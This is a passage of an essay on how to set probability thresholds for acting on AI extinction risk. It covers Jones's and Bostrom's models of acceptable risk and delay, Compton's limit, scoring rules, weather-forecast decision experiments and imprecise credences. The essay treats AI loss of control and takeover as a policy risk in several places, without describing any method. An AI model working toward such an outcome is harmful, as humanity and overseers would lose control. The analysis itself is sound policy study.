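Halving mortality makes such a difference because the ceiling on the value of extra wealth doesn't apply to extra years of life. In the model, it would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and that gain makes a one-in-four chance of dying now more acceptable. If Hubinger's 10% were exactly right, a society with a γ of 2 should refuse an AI that brought only wealth, however much, but accept one that also halved mortality.

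Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the threshold. When Jones reduced the rate at which the model discounts the future, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth at a γ of 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. It falls to zero if people don't discount the future at all, because they would be risking an endless future for a limited improvement. With mortality halved, the same change raised the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, since future people would live longer too. Part of that rise comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster when fewer people die. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%.

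Even 50% seems far too high as a guide to policy, largely because Jones compares using the AI now with never using it. People who care equally about all future generations would lose very little by waiting a few decades for the same medicine at a lower risk, and Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced. He also notes that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and their thresholds would be lower.

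### How much to spend on safety

Two years later, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that people will build advanced AI in any case and asked how much they should spend on making it safer. Jones starts from the fact that US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

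The main calculation assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year. This rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation the size of today's population, and falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% and to zero if it is 0.1%. Jones's approximate formula implies that the first dollar becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.3%. Each further dollar buys less safety than the last and needs a higher probability to justify it, so a budget offers many possible action thresholds.

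The least certain input to these percentages is how much extinction risk the money would remove, which nobody has data on. Jones tried 10 million combinations of assumptions, with the risk between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the cases, all of which combined a low risk with money that did little to reduce it. Two people could therefore agree that a large safety budget would be wasted, one because they think AI extinction is very unlikely and the other because they think it is quite likely but have no idea how to prevent it.

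### Dying while waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended the highest threshold of all, at least when the measure is the life expectancy of people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a superintelligence that worked as intended could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching it immediately and never launching it, and p is the risk of extinction, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below 97%.

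The 97% depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give 33%. If people care 3% less about each successive year, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the limit for the original 1,400 years falls to about 44%. Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, although it is a fair bet under the simple calculation. Because that calculation counts only expected years of life, a treatment that was certain to kill 96 people in every 100 and give the other four their 1,400 years would also count as worthwhile.

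Bostrom's more useful models allow for delay. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. At the mortality rate he assumes, 2.5% of the people who might have benefited die during a year's delay. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula implies that waiting is worthwhile only when the starting risk is above about 19%. The best delay is about eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and a little over nine years from 50%. The option to wait lowers the threshold for an immediate launch from 97% to 19%, even though what people stand to gain or lose stays the same.

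He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. A short pause then would remove more risk per month than an earlier one, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months to a few years.

All these results count only people who are already alive. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he had set aside future generations, though they would matter to an overall judgement. He had argued in earlier work that, if future generations are included, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. One LessWrong reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a vague case for acceleration despite this caveat. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read it as an argument for accelerationism,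 which he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom denies that his models support any particular policy. But readers who remember only "97%" will miss that it applies to a choice between launching today and never launching, which no government faces.

### Compton's limit

The limit of three in a million that Pearl Buck attributed to Arthur Compton is at the other extreme. Read as a break-even probability, it implies how much the atomic bomb was worth to him. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all is about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed well over 10,000 people a day on average. If Compton had counted only the living, shortening the war by one day could have justified a higher risk than he supposedly allowed. Either he gave great weight to future generations or, more probably, he didn't set the limit by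 calculating whether the benefits justified the risk.

To apply a limit that low, the physicists would also have needed to be sure that the chance of a mistake in their own reasoning was well below three in a million. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when the designers of a thermonuclear bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They were experts working on a well-understood problem, and AI developers have no theory as precise as theirs.

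William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, discusses the same episode in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He thinks even a 1-in-1,000 chance of igniting the atmosphere would probably have been too high. For risky decisions about AI, he wants the benefits to exceed the harms by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold, in case the calculations are wrong. In Jones's case of 10% annual growth and a γ of 2, a tenfold margin would cut the acceptable risk from 4.9% to about 0.5%.

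In 2025, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students applied Compton's example to AI. They defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence ends with humanity losing control of the Earth, and Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate it. His own estimate was above 90%. The name is confusing because the number in Buck's story was the highest risk Compton would accept, while Tegmark's is an estimate of the risk people are taking. A company that published its Compton constant would still have to say how high the probability would need to be for it to stop building.

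### When the loss is enormous

The formula is awkward for anyone who thinks extinction would be almost infinitely bad, because p* shrinks towards zero as L grows. If the regulator's accident caused a loss of a billion units instead of a thousand, the safeguard would be worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 50 million, and the pause at 1 in 10 million. With a large enough L, a risk that nobody could distinguish from zero would justify an absurdly expensive measure. Critics see this as a reason to distrust the whole approach, because whoever chooses L can get any answer they like.

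The usual reply is that the action may have catastrophic risks of its own. Suppose a pause adds a probability q of some other disaster that is just as bad, perhaps because a less careful country takes the lead. Its expected cost is then C + qL, and the break-even probability becomes

p* = C/(eL) + q/e.

However large L is, the threshold can't fall below q/e. If the pause removes 90% of the original risk but adds a 1% chance of extinction from another cause, it is worthwhile only if the original risk is above about 1.1%. When L is very large, the price of the pause hardly matters, and the regulator has to compare one probability of catastrophe with another. If q is greater than e, no probability of an AI accident could justify the pause.

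Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might drive development underground or into the military, or allow computing power to accumulate so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. Without superintelligence, people would also remain exposed to pandemics and wars that it might help prevent. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs such background dangers against the danger of deploying AI too early, and finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity and that people who care only about their own survival should accept even higher risks.

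This reply doesn't cover every harm of delay. Bostrom stresses that 170,000 people die every day, mostly from causes that better medicine might prevent. Those deaths are a very large harm, but they don't end humanity, so they belong in C and not in q. They can outweigh a substantial risk of extinction for someone who counts only the living. But if all the generations that might follow get full weight, the deaths become negligible as L grows, and only rival threats to humanity's survival can keep the threshold above zero.

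The reply also creates a problem for people who turned to thresholds to avoid guessing at probabilities. Estimating q requires forecasting how governments and rival companies would respond to a pause that has never happened, which is at least as hard as forecasting the accident. Saunders worries more about the harm from acting than the harm from holding back when a failure would be irreversible, and precautionary rules build a similar preference into policy. But a war caused by a pause would be irreversible too, and a regulator that leaves q out of its calculation is in effect assuming that q is zero.

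## What a threshold reveals and hides about a credence

When Ann, Ben and Carla all advise the regulator to act above 2%, they reveal nothing about how likely they think the accident is. To learn more, the regulator has to ask what each of them would do now. If Ben would buy the safeguard, his credence must be at least 2%, and if Ann wouldn't, hers must be at most 2%. Each choice gives only one bound on the adviser's credence, and the regulator can infer it only by knowing how the adviser sees the stakes.

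### From choices to a credence

A longer menu puts tighter limits on a person's credence. On the four-option menu, anyone who picks the safeguard must have a credence between 2.45% and 20%. That range is still wide, since one buyer could think the accident eight times as likely as another buyer does.

The regulator can estimate Ben's credence more precisely by offering only the safeguard and varying its price. The safeguard breaks even at 4.8% if it costs 24 units and at 5.2% if it costs 26, so if Ben would pay 24 but not 26, his credence is between those percentages. With more prices, the regulator could narrow the range as much as it liked. A complete set of yes-or-no answers is therefore equivalent to a credence. This is the betting method of Ramsey and de Finetti, with a safeguard in place of the ticket.

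The regulator can't work out a person's credence from their threshold without knowing the stakes. Ben will pay up to 25 units, which is his credence multiplied by the share of risk the safeguard removes and by the loss. Someone with a credence of 0.5% who thought the accident would cost 10,000 units would also pay up to 25, so they would give the same answer as Ben at every price. People can agree on what a $100 ticket pays, but they disagree about how bad extinction would be, so their credences are harder to infer from their choices about AI safety than they would be from bets.

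### One forecast for many users

A choice between two actions depends only on whether a credence is above or below a threshold. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If she carries it, she loses 1 unit of utility if it rains and 2 if it doesn't. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. She should therefore carry it if her credence in rain is above 40%. Credences of 45% and 95% would both lead her to carry it, so they are equally good for this decision.

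Levinstein assumes that the umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but the safeguard does affect whether the accident happens. The regulator therefore has to ask its advisers how likely the accident is without the safeguard.

Precision becomes useful when people don't know which decisions they will face. The statistician Mark Schervish established this connection in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), generalizing work that Shuford and colleagues had begun in 1966, according to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009). His theorem is about proper scoring rules, which grade forecasts so that forecasters expect to do best by reporting their true credence. Penalizing forecasters by the distance between forecast and outcome is not proper. If Ben reported his true 5%, he would expect a penalty of 0.095, but if he reported zero, he would expect only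 0.05. The Brier score, which squares the distance, is proper. Under it, Ben expects a penalty of 0.0475 if he reports 5% and 0.05 if he reports zero.

Schervish showed that any reasonably well-behaved proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of the losses from two-action decisions, each with its own break-even probability. The Brier score weights all break-even probabilities equally.

Suppose ten agencies must each decide whether to take a precaution against the same event. Their break-even probabilities are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. An agency with a break-even probability of p* loses p* if it takes the precaution needlessly, and 1 − p* if it doesn't take it and the event happens. The regulator's safeguard fits this pattern, since the regulator loses 10 units if it buys needlessly and a net 490 if it fails to buy before an accident, a ratio of 2 to 98. All ten agencies rely on the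 same forecaster, who puts the event's probability at 30%.

| Agencies' break-even probabilities | What they do | Total loss if the event happens | Total loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 15%, 25% | Take the precaution | 0 | 0.45 |
| 35%, 45% and so on up to 95% | Do nothing | 2.45 | 0 |

The average loss per agency is 0.245 if the event happens and 0.045 if it doesn't. Doubling these gives 0.49 and 0.09, which are exactly the forecaster's Brier scores, 0.7² and 0.3². With a continuous range of agencies, each at its own threshold t, the sums become integrals, and for any forecast x

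2∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − x)² and 2∫₀ˣ t dt = x².

The example also shows why forecasters should expect a worse score if they misreport their credence. If the forecaster believes 30% but says 50%, the agencies at 35% and 45% will take the precaution, though at 30% they shouldn't. This adds 0.05 to one agency's expected loss and 0.15 to the other's. Doubling the average added loss across all ten agencies gives 0.04, which is how much worse the forecaster should expect to score.

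Every agency could tell from the 30% forecast whether to act, although the forecaster knew none of their thresholds. Had the forecaster announced only that the probability was above 25%, the three agencies with the lowest thresholds would have known to act, but the other seven would not have known what to do. Unlike a threshold, which helps only users with the same stakes, a credence can help every user. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) extends the point to decisions with any number of options, where someone who reports a credence can leave others to choose the best action given that credence.

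Other scoring rules give some users more weight than others. Under the logarithmic score, a threshold of 1% gets about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that this weight grows without limit near 0 and 1, so the logarithmic and Brier scores can rank forecasting methods differently. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which is why it barely penalized the imaginary forecaster who never went below 1%. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.5% misleads only users whose thresholds lie between the two, and that interval is one two-hundredth of the full range.

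Most proposed thresholds for extinction are low, so the logarithmic score seems the better choice for grading extinction forecasts. But Levinstein points out that it can give too much weight to differences between very small probabilities. A homeowner will pay much more for fire insurance at a risk of 1% than at 0.01%, but will ignore the difference between one in a million and one in ten million.

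### When advisers give only a threshold

A recommendation depends on a person's values and opinions about what works, as well as their beliefs about the risk. Suppose two officials both refuse to buy the safeguard. One has Ann's credence of 0.5%. The other has Ben's 5% but thinks the safeguard would remove only a tenth of the risk, which puts its break-even probability at 10%. An engineer could persuade the second official by building a better safeguard, but this would do little to persuade the first, who thinks an accident is much less likely. Someone who knows only that both refused can't tell which argument would work on which official.

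Large changes in credence can also go unnoticed. Ann's credence could rise from 0.5% to 1.9%, nearly quadrupling the expected loss from 5 units to 19, and she would still advise against the safeguard. A further rise to 2.1% would reverse her advice while adding only 2 units to the expected loss. Someone who saw only her recommendations would see no change until the reversal, which would look like a sudden change of mind.

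A third party can't properly combine recommendations either. If three officials have credences of 0.5%, 1.5% and 10%, two of them will vote against the safeguard, yet their average credence is 4%, twice the 2% threshold. Averaging isn't always the best way to combine credences, and *Every pooling rule has its world* matches methods to situations and stakes. But all of these methods need the probabilities, which a vote doesn't reveal.

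The same problem arises with new evidence. Suppose a safety test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the accident is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, everyone should multiply their odds by ten. Ann's credence should rise from 0.5% to 4.8%, and she should now buy the safeguard. Someone who started at 0.1% should rise only to about 1% and still refuse. Both refused before the test, and an outsider who knew only that couldn't tell which of them the result should persuade.

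For the same reason, a threshold isn't enough to decide whether more research is worth paying for. Suppose the regulator can commission a study before choosing between the safeguard and nothing. The study has an 80% chance of raising an alarm if the accident is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't.

| Credence before the study | After an alarm | After no alarm | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
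| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.965 |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% | 3.65 |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% | 0 |

At a credence of 0.1% or 20%, the study is worthless because neither result would move the credence across 2% and change the decision. At 5%, it is worth up to 3.65 units because, if it raises no alarm, the regulator can avoid buying a safeguard it probably doesn't need. People with any of these credences could sincerely say "act above 2%", so a regulator that had heard only this wouldn't know whether to pay for the study.

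### When advisers give only a probability

An adviser who gives only a probability leaves the regulator to supply everything else the decision depends on, including the size of the loss. At a credence of 10%, the safeguard is the best of the four options if the accident would cause a loss of 1,000 units. If the loss would be 10,000 units, the pause is best, because the probability above which the pause is better than the safeguard falls from 20% to 2%.

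It is also hard to know where accuracy matters without knowing the stakes. On the original menu, 3% and 19% lead to the same choice, but 19% and 21% don't. The stakes also affect which evidence is worth having. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice thinks her baseball team has a 50% chance of winning. She can either find out who is pitching, which would move her credence to 75% or 25%, or take a one-in-five chance of learning the result for certain. She should prefer the pitcher's name if she measures accuracy by the Brier score, and the one-in-five chance if she uses the logarithmic score. A funder faces a similar choice between research that would shift everyone's estimate of AI risk a little and research that would probably fail but might settle the question. A p(doom) doesn't help the funder choose unless they know which decisions depend on it.

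Finally, speakers face no penalty for stating a probability they don't believe. Suppose Ben believes 5% but says 20%, hoping to frighten the regulator into a pause. If he were graded by the Brier score, he would expect to do worse by 0.0225. But extinction forecasts can be graded only if extinction doesn't happen, and in that case a forecast of zero always scores best. Buying the safeguard with his own money would be better evidence of what Ben believes, but announcing a threshold carries no more penalty than announcing a probability.

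### Salting the roads

These comparisons assume that people reason perfectly from what they are given. In practice, they may misjudge a probability or ignore good advice. The best evidence on this comes from a series of experiments about icy roads, beginning with *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012). *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiments in detail.

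In the first experiment, 304 students each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 simulated winter days. Each day they could either spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Students who managed their virtual budget well received a few real dollars.

All of them saw a forecast of the overnight temperature. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw the probability of freezing, and a third saw this as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". A fourth group received advice from a "Decision Support Aid", which recommended salting whenever the probability reached 17% but didn't display the probability. LeClerc also made half of the forecasts much less accurate than the rest. The students who saw the more accurate half first produced these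 results:

| Forecast | Average daily shortfall from the best policy | Days with a 17–23% chance of freezing when they didn't salt | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 51% | 2.14 |
| With advice | $293 | 51% | 2.21 |
| With probability | $223 | 65% | 2.58 |
| With frequency | $205 | 54% | 2.82 |

Both numerical formats led to better decisions than the temperature alone, and advice made no significant difference. But among students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the format didn't significantly affect the quality of decisions.

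Students who saw the probability did worst just above the break-even point, where they failed to salt on about two thirds of the days. When LeClerc asked about strategies, only two of the students without advice mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. Those who gave a cut-off for the probability put it at 31% on average, almost twice the correct figure, even though they had been given a reliable probability and all the stakes.

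The students with advice had somebody else's threshold applied for them and mostly ignored it, following the aid for only three days on average. LeClerc suspected that they didn't see where the recommendations came from, so in a second experiment some students read an explanation of the 17% rule, including the arithmetic. The explanation made no difference to their trust or to the overall value of their decisions, though students with advice made somewhat fewer errors near the threshold than those without.

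A third experiment gave students both the advice and the probability of freezing. They did clearly better than students who saw only the temperature, and LeClerc recommends the combination. But no group in that experiment saw the probability alone, so the improvement may have come entirely from the probability. Students who saw both still failed to salt on 60% of the days just above the threshold, compared with 55% for students who saw only the temperature.

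### False alarms and replications

The aid often seemed wrong, which was another reason to distrust it. It recommended salting on 42 of the 60 days with more accurate forecasts, and the roads didn't freeze on 25 of those 42. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, studied the effect of such false alarms. They lowered the penalty to $5,000, which raised the break-even probability to 20%, and programmed the aid to recommend salting at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%.

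This time, some students received only the advice and others also received the probability, which allows a fair test of what the probability adds. When the aid used the correct threshold of 20%, adding the probability cut the average expected cost from $1,050 a day to $991 and made students more likely to follow the advice. Raising the threshold to 30% reduced false alarms but had no significant effect on expected cost or on students' likelihood of following the advice.

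False alarms would be far more common with the thresholds people discuss for AI. A regulator that buys the safeguard whenever the risk is just above 2% won't need it about 49 times in 50, even if its estimates are perfect. The students gave up on good advice when it was wrong about three times in five. If governments react similarly, they may abandon a recommendation that came without a probability if nothing happens for many years.

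Replications have given mixed results. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, ran the task online with 261 adults. One group saw only the temperature, one saw the probability and one saw the advice. Those who saw the probability trusted the forecast more than those who saw only the temperature, but the three groups made about equally good decisions. Participants were paid a flat dollar however well they did, which Grounds suggests gave them too little reason to think carefully. People who were better with numbers made better decisions in every group, including those with no probabilities to interpret.

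*The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024) compares probabilities with the usual American tornado warning, which marks an area on a map that people are either inside or outside. When the researchers drew the boundary at a 10% chance of a tornado, people given probabilities made the right decision about sheltering more often when the chance was high and less often when it was low, and did no better overall than people given the plain warning. When the boundary was at about 30%, people given probabilities did better. The value of a probability therefore depends partly on the warning it is compared with, and a yes-or-no warning with a sensible threshold can do just as well.

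### A night at zero degrees

In all of these road experiments, students saw each night's temperature right after deciding, and LeClerc had made sure that the forecast probabilities were reliable. Nobody can provide that feedback or ensure that reliability for an AI catastrophe, so the finding that people trust forecasts with probabilities may not carry over. The failure to work out a threshold seems more likely to carry over, because the students failed even with immediate feedback and reliable probabilities.

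LeClerc's nearest approach to a catastrophe was a single night when the temperature might plunge to 0°F. Protection required a special salt that cost $2,000, and the penalty for going without it was $12,000, so the break-even probability was again 17%. Different students faced different chances of the plunge, and there were only about two dozen in each group. Their decisions nevertheless differed sharply depending on how LeClerc described the risk:

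| What students saw | Bought protection at a 10% chance | Bought protection at a 31% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 28% | 83% |
| Temperature and probability | 15% | 29% |
| Temperature and odds compared with a typical winter night | 41% | 91% |

At a 31% chance, protection was clearly worth buying, and most students who saw only a temperature of 2°F bought it, but most of those who also saw the probability did not. If the public reacts to a p(doom) the same way, a figure like "10%" could reassure people more than a vaguer warning would. Telling students that the temperature drop was many times more likely than usual prompted the most precaution, but it also led two fifths of them to buy protection when the chance was 10%, too low to justify the price. LeClerc calculated those relative odds from about a hundred years of weather records, and AI has no comparable record to provide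 a baseline.

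## Choosing when no single probability is defensible

Carla will say only that the chance of an AI accident is between 0.1% and 20%, and the safeguard's break-even probability of 2% lies inside that range. The regulator could press her for a single number, but she might reasonably reply that she would be making it up. The regulator then needs a way to choose based on the range.

### Known risks, shaky credences and deep uncertainty

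Roulette is a known risk because everybody agrees on the odds, even though nobody knows where the ball will land. Under deep uncertainty, people lack that agreement. In *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) use a definition from earlier work by Lempert and others, which says that uncertainty is deep when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, at least one of three things: the models that describe how a system works, the probabilities of the key quantities in those models, or the value of the possible outcomes.

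The regulator's situation meets this definition even if it ignores Carla, because Ann and Ben disagree about the probability. Disputes about AI catastrophe usually involve all three parts of the definition. People disagree about how a superintelligence would behave, how likely disaster is, and how much weight future generations deserve.

Deep uncertainty also differs from a single credence held with little confidence. Suppose Ben says "5%, but I'd change my mind easily". An expected value calculation treats his 5% the same as one drawn from decades of accident records, so he should buy the safeguard. His low confidence matters only when he decides whether to pay for more research or how much to revise his estimate when new evidence arrives. Carla's doubts go further, because she doesn't think 5% describes her opinion any better than 1% or 10%.

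In 1921, the economist Frank Knight similarly distinguished risks, which have known probabilities, from uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Forty years later, Daniel Ellsberg described a bet in which the difference matters. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of those same people would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue".

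No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the reverse, because "not red" wins on blue or yellow and "not blue" wins on red or yellow. The choices make sense if people prefer to bet on odds they know. The chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of "not red" is 2/3, while the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

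Perhaps these people are making a mistake, or suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions this explanation, as well as experiments in which the pattern was rarer than commonly thought. The philosopher Isaac Levi nevertheless thought that people are sometimes right to refuse to give a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes him as writing that the refusal may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence makes any exact figure arbitrary.

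Philosophers call a belief like Carla's an imprecise credence and represent it with a set of probabilities, in her case those between 0.1% and 20%. If every probability in the set justifies buying the safeguard, Carla should buy it. At a price of 10 units, some of them justify buying it and others don't.

This disagreement differs from indifference. If Carla were indifferent at 10 units, a discount of 1 unit would persuade her to buy. But at 9 units the safeguard breaks even at 1.8%, which is still inside her range, so she remains undecided. The whole committee would agree to buy only if the price were below 0.5 units and agree to refuse only if it were above 100, whereas Ben switches from buying to refusing at exactly 25.

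### Three rules for an undecided adviser

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that people in Carla's position judge each option by its worst expected result. For Carla, the worst case is a 20% chance of the accident. Her expected loss is 200 units without the safeguard and 110 with it, including its price, so she should buy it.

Another rule is to minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available. If Carla buys and the chance is really 0.1%, her regret is 9.5 units. If she refuses and the chance is really 20%, her regret is 90 units, so under this rule she should buy.

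Levi's rule is more permissive. It allows any option that is best at some probability in the range, so Carla may buy the safeguard or refuse it.

When the only choice is between the safeguard and nothing, each rule amounts to comparing one part of the range with the break-even probability:

| Rule | When to buy | Carla's figure | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | The top of the range is above 2% | 20% | Buy |
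| Smallest maximum regret | The midpoint is above 2% | 10.05% | Buy |
| Levi's rule | Required only if the bottom is above 2%; optional if the range includes 2% | 0.1% | Either |

The regret rule therefore gives the same advice here as a single credence of 10.05%, so someone who adopts it to avoid a point estimate still ends up acting on one. The worst-case rule depends only on the top of the range, so it would treat "18% to 20%" exactly like "0.1% to 20%". Levi's rule reflects Carla's doubts most faithfully, but it gives the regulator the least help.

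The rules differ more on the four-option menu. Under the worst-case rule, the safeguard and the pause tie, each with an expected loss of 110 units at 20%, the top of Carla's range. If she raised the top to 21%, the rule would select the pause, which costs 80 units more. The regret rule would select the safeguard until the top of the range passed about 42%. Levi's rule would permit all four options, including doing nothing.

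The decision theorist Brian Hill has suggested making ranges less paralysing by demanding more confidence in a belief when the stakes are higher. Suppose Carla is fairly confident that the chance is between 3% and 8%, but very confident only that it is between 0.1% and 20%. For a minor decision, she can use the narrow range. If buying the safeguard counts as minor, she should buy it, because the whole range is above 2%. For a major decision such as the pause, she has to use the wide range and then apply one of the other rules.

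This matches how people ordinarily behave, since most will act on a hunch when choosing a restaurant but not when choosing a surgeon. But Hill's proposal depends on how people measure the stakes. The decision about the safeguard is minor judged by its price but major judged by the accident it might prevent. If every decision about extinction counts as major, Carla always has to use her widest range for such decisions, so the proposal helps least with the question that made her hesitate.

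### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, developed a method called robust decision making that postpones the question of probability. Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and even dangerous for problems like climate change. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the alternative as a cycle. People set out their goals and options, use a computer to simulate each option in many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and then weigh the trade-offs or design a better option.

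Sriver and colleagues applied the method to the Port of Los Angeles, where high-voltage lines run beneath the terminals, 2.8 metres above mean sea level. The port had to decide whether to spend an extra 1% on its next upgrade to protect a terminal against extreme floods. Waiting could be much more expensive if the sea rose quickly, but the money would be wasted if it didn't.

Sriver and colleagues used ordinary probabilities for the gradual sea-level rise that past measurements support, which scientists understood fairly well. They set only a range for each of five quantities that scientists understood less well: when rapid ice melt might begin, how fast it would raise the sea, how much more variable daily sea levels might become, how long the terminal would last, and how often it could flood before the port had to rebuild early.

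They then drew 500 combinations from those ranges and calculated the costs in each. The protection passed a cost-benefit test in 173 of these futures and failed in 327. In a few of the futures where it passed, it saved up to 20 times what it cost. A search algorithm looked for a simple description of the futures where the protection passed and found three conditions: about two metres of sea-level rise by 2100, a terminal that lasts more than 50 years, and a noticeable increase in the variability of daily sea levels. The protection passed in 109 of the 113 futures that met all three conditions, but it also passed in 64 futures that did not.

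They considered probability only after this. The protection was worth buying if the chance of all three conditions occurring together was at least 7%. Two sets of projections put the chance of the sea-level condition at 14% and 16%, so there would need to be a roughly even chance that the other two conditions both held as well. But the evidence that daily sea levels would become more variable was weak. Some studies found no change, and the upper limit in one set of projections barely reached the required level.

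Analysts using this method ask how likely extreme flooding would have to be for us to change course, instead of how likely it is. The answer is a break-even probability for a combination of conditions that the analysts discovered, rather than for an event they chose in advance. People who disagree about sea levels can see which disagreements matter. For example, the frequency of flooding that the port could tolerate turned out to be relatively unimportant.

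The regulator could do the same if its advisers also dispute how well its safeguard works. It could report that the safeguard is worth buying only if the chance of the accident multiplied by the share of the risk removed is at least 1%. The accident would have to be at least 2% likely if the safeguard removes half the risk, and at least 10% likely if it removes a tenth. An adviser who can't defend an exact probability may still be able to say that the accident is less than 10% likely.

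The method still uses probabilities. To calculate the 7%, Sriver and colleagues weighted all the futures that met the three conditions equally, and did the same for those that didn't. They acknowledge that the threshold would be higher if the futures with the largest savings were less likely than the rest. They also compared their method with a conventional analysis that assigned probabilities to everything from the start, and the two led to similar investment recommendations. The method mainly helps people see which parts of the analysis rely on weak evidence, so they can argue about those parts.

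### Objections to ranges

A sceptic can ask why Carla's range starts at 0.1% and not at 0.08%. If her evidence is too poor to support a single probability, it is hard to see how it supports two exact endpoints, and replacing each endpoint with a range only repeats the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a range is a model of belief and should be no more complicated than its purpose requires. This reply works well for the choice between the safeguard and nothing under Levi's rule, because the advice is the same whether the range ends at 15% or 25%. It works badly for the longer menu under the worst-case rule, where moving an endpoint by one percentage point was enough to change the advice to a pause.

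Ranges can also widen as evidence arrives. Suppose a safety test raises an alarm, and an alarm is ten times as likely if the accident is coming. Updating every credence in Carla's range gives 1% to 71%, which is much wider than before and still includes 2%. After a second, independent alarm, the range is 9% to 96%. All of it is now above 2%, so she should buy the safeguard under any of the three rules. But if she had started with 0% to 100%, no number of alarms would have changed her range, so she has to rule out some probabilities at the start if she wants to learn from the evidence. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this inability to learn as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance.

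The philosopher Roger White described a stranger case. Carla knows nothing about some claim. A friend who knows whether it is true paints over both sides of a fair coin, then writes "true" on one side and "false" on the other, with the correct answer on the heads side. Before the toss, Carla's credence in heads is 50%. The coin lands with "true" facing up, which means that it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it isn't. Her credence in heads should now equal her credence in the claim, which is the whole range from 0% to 100%. The same would have happened if "false" had faced up, so she knew before looking that her credence in heads would go from 50% to that range.

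Defenders answer that each member of Carla's imaginary committee has updated correctly. A member who was sure the claim was true should become sure of heads, and one who was sure it was false should become sure of tails. This seems correct, but it is awkward for anyone who expects research to settle an argument. Sriver and colleagues note that projections of sea-level rise moved apart in recent decades as scientists improved their models. A regulator that funds a study of AI risk may likewise find that its advisers' estimates span a wider range afterwards, even though none of them reasoned badly.

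The philosopher Adam Elga raises a more practical worry about decisions over time. He imagines two bets, offered one after the other, on one toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Under Levi's rule, someone whose credence in heads runs from 0% to 100% may refuse both bets in turn, even though accepting both would have guaranteed a $5 gain.

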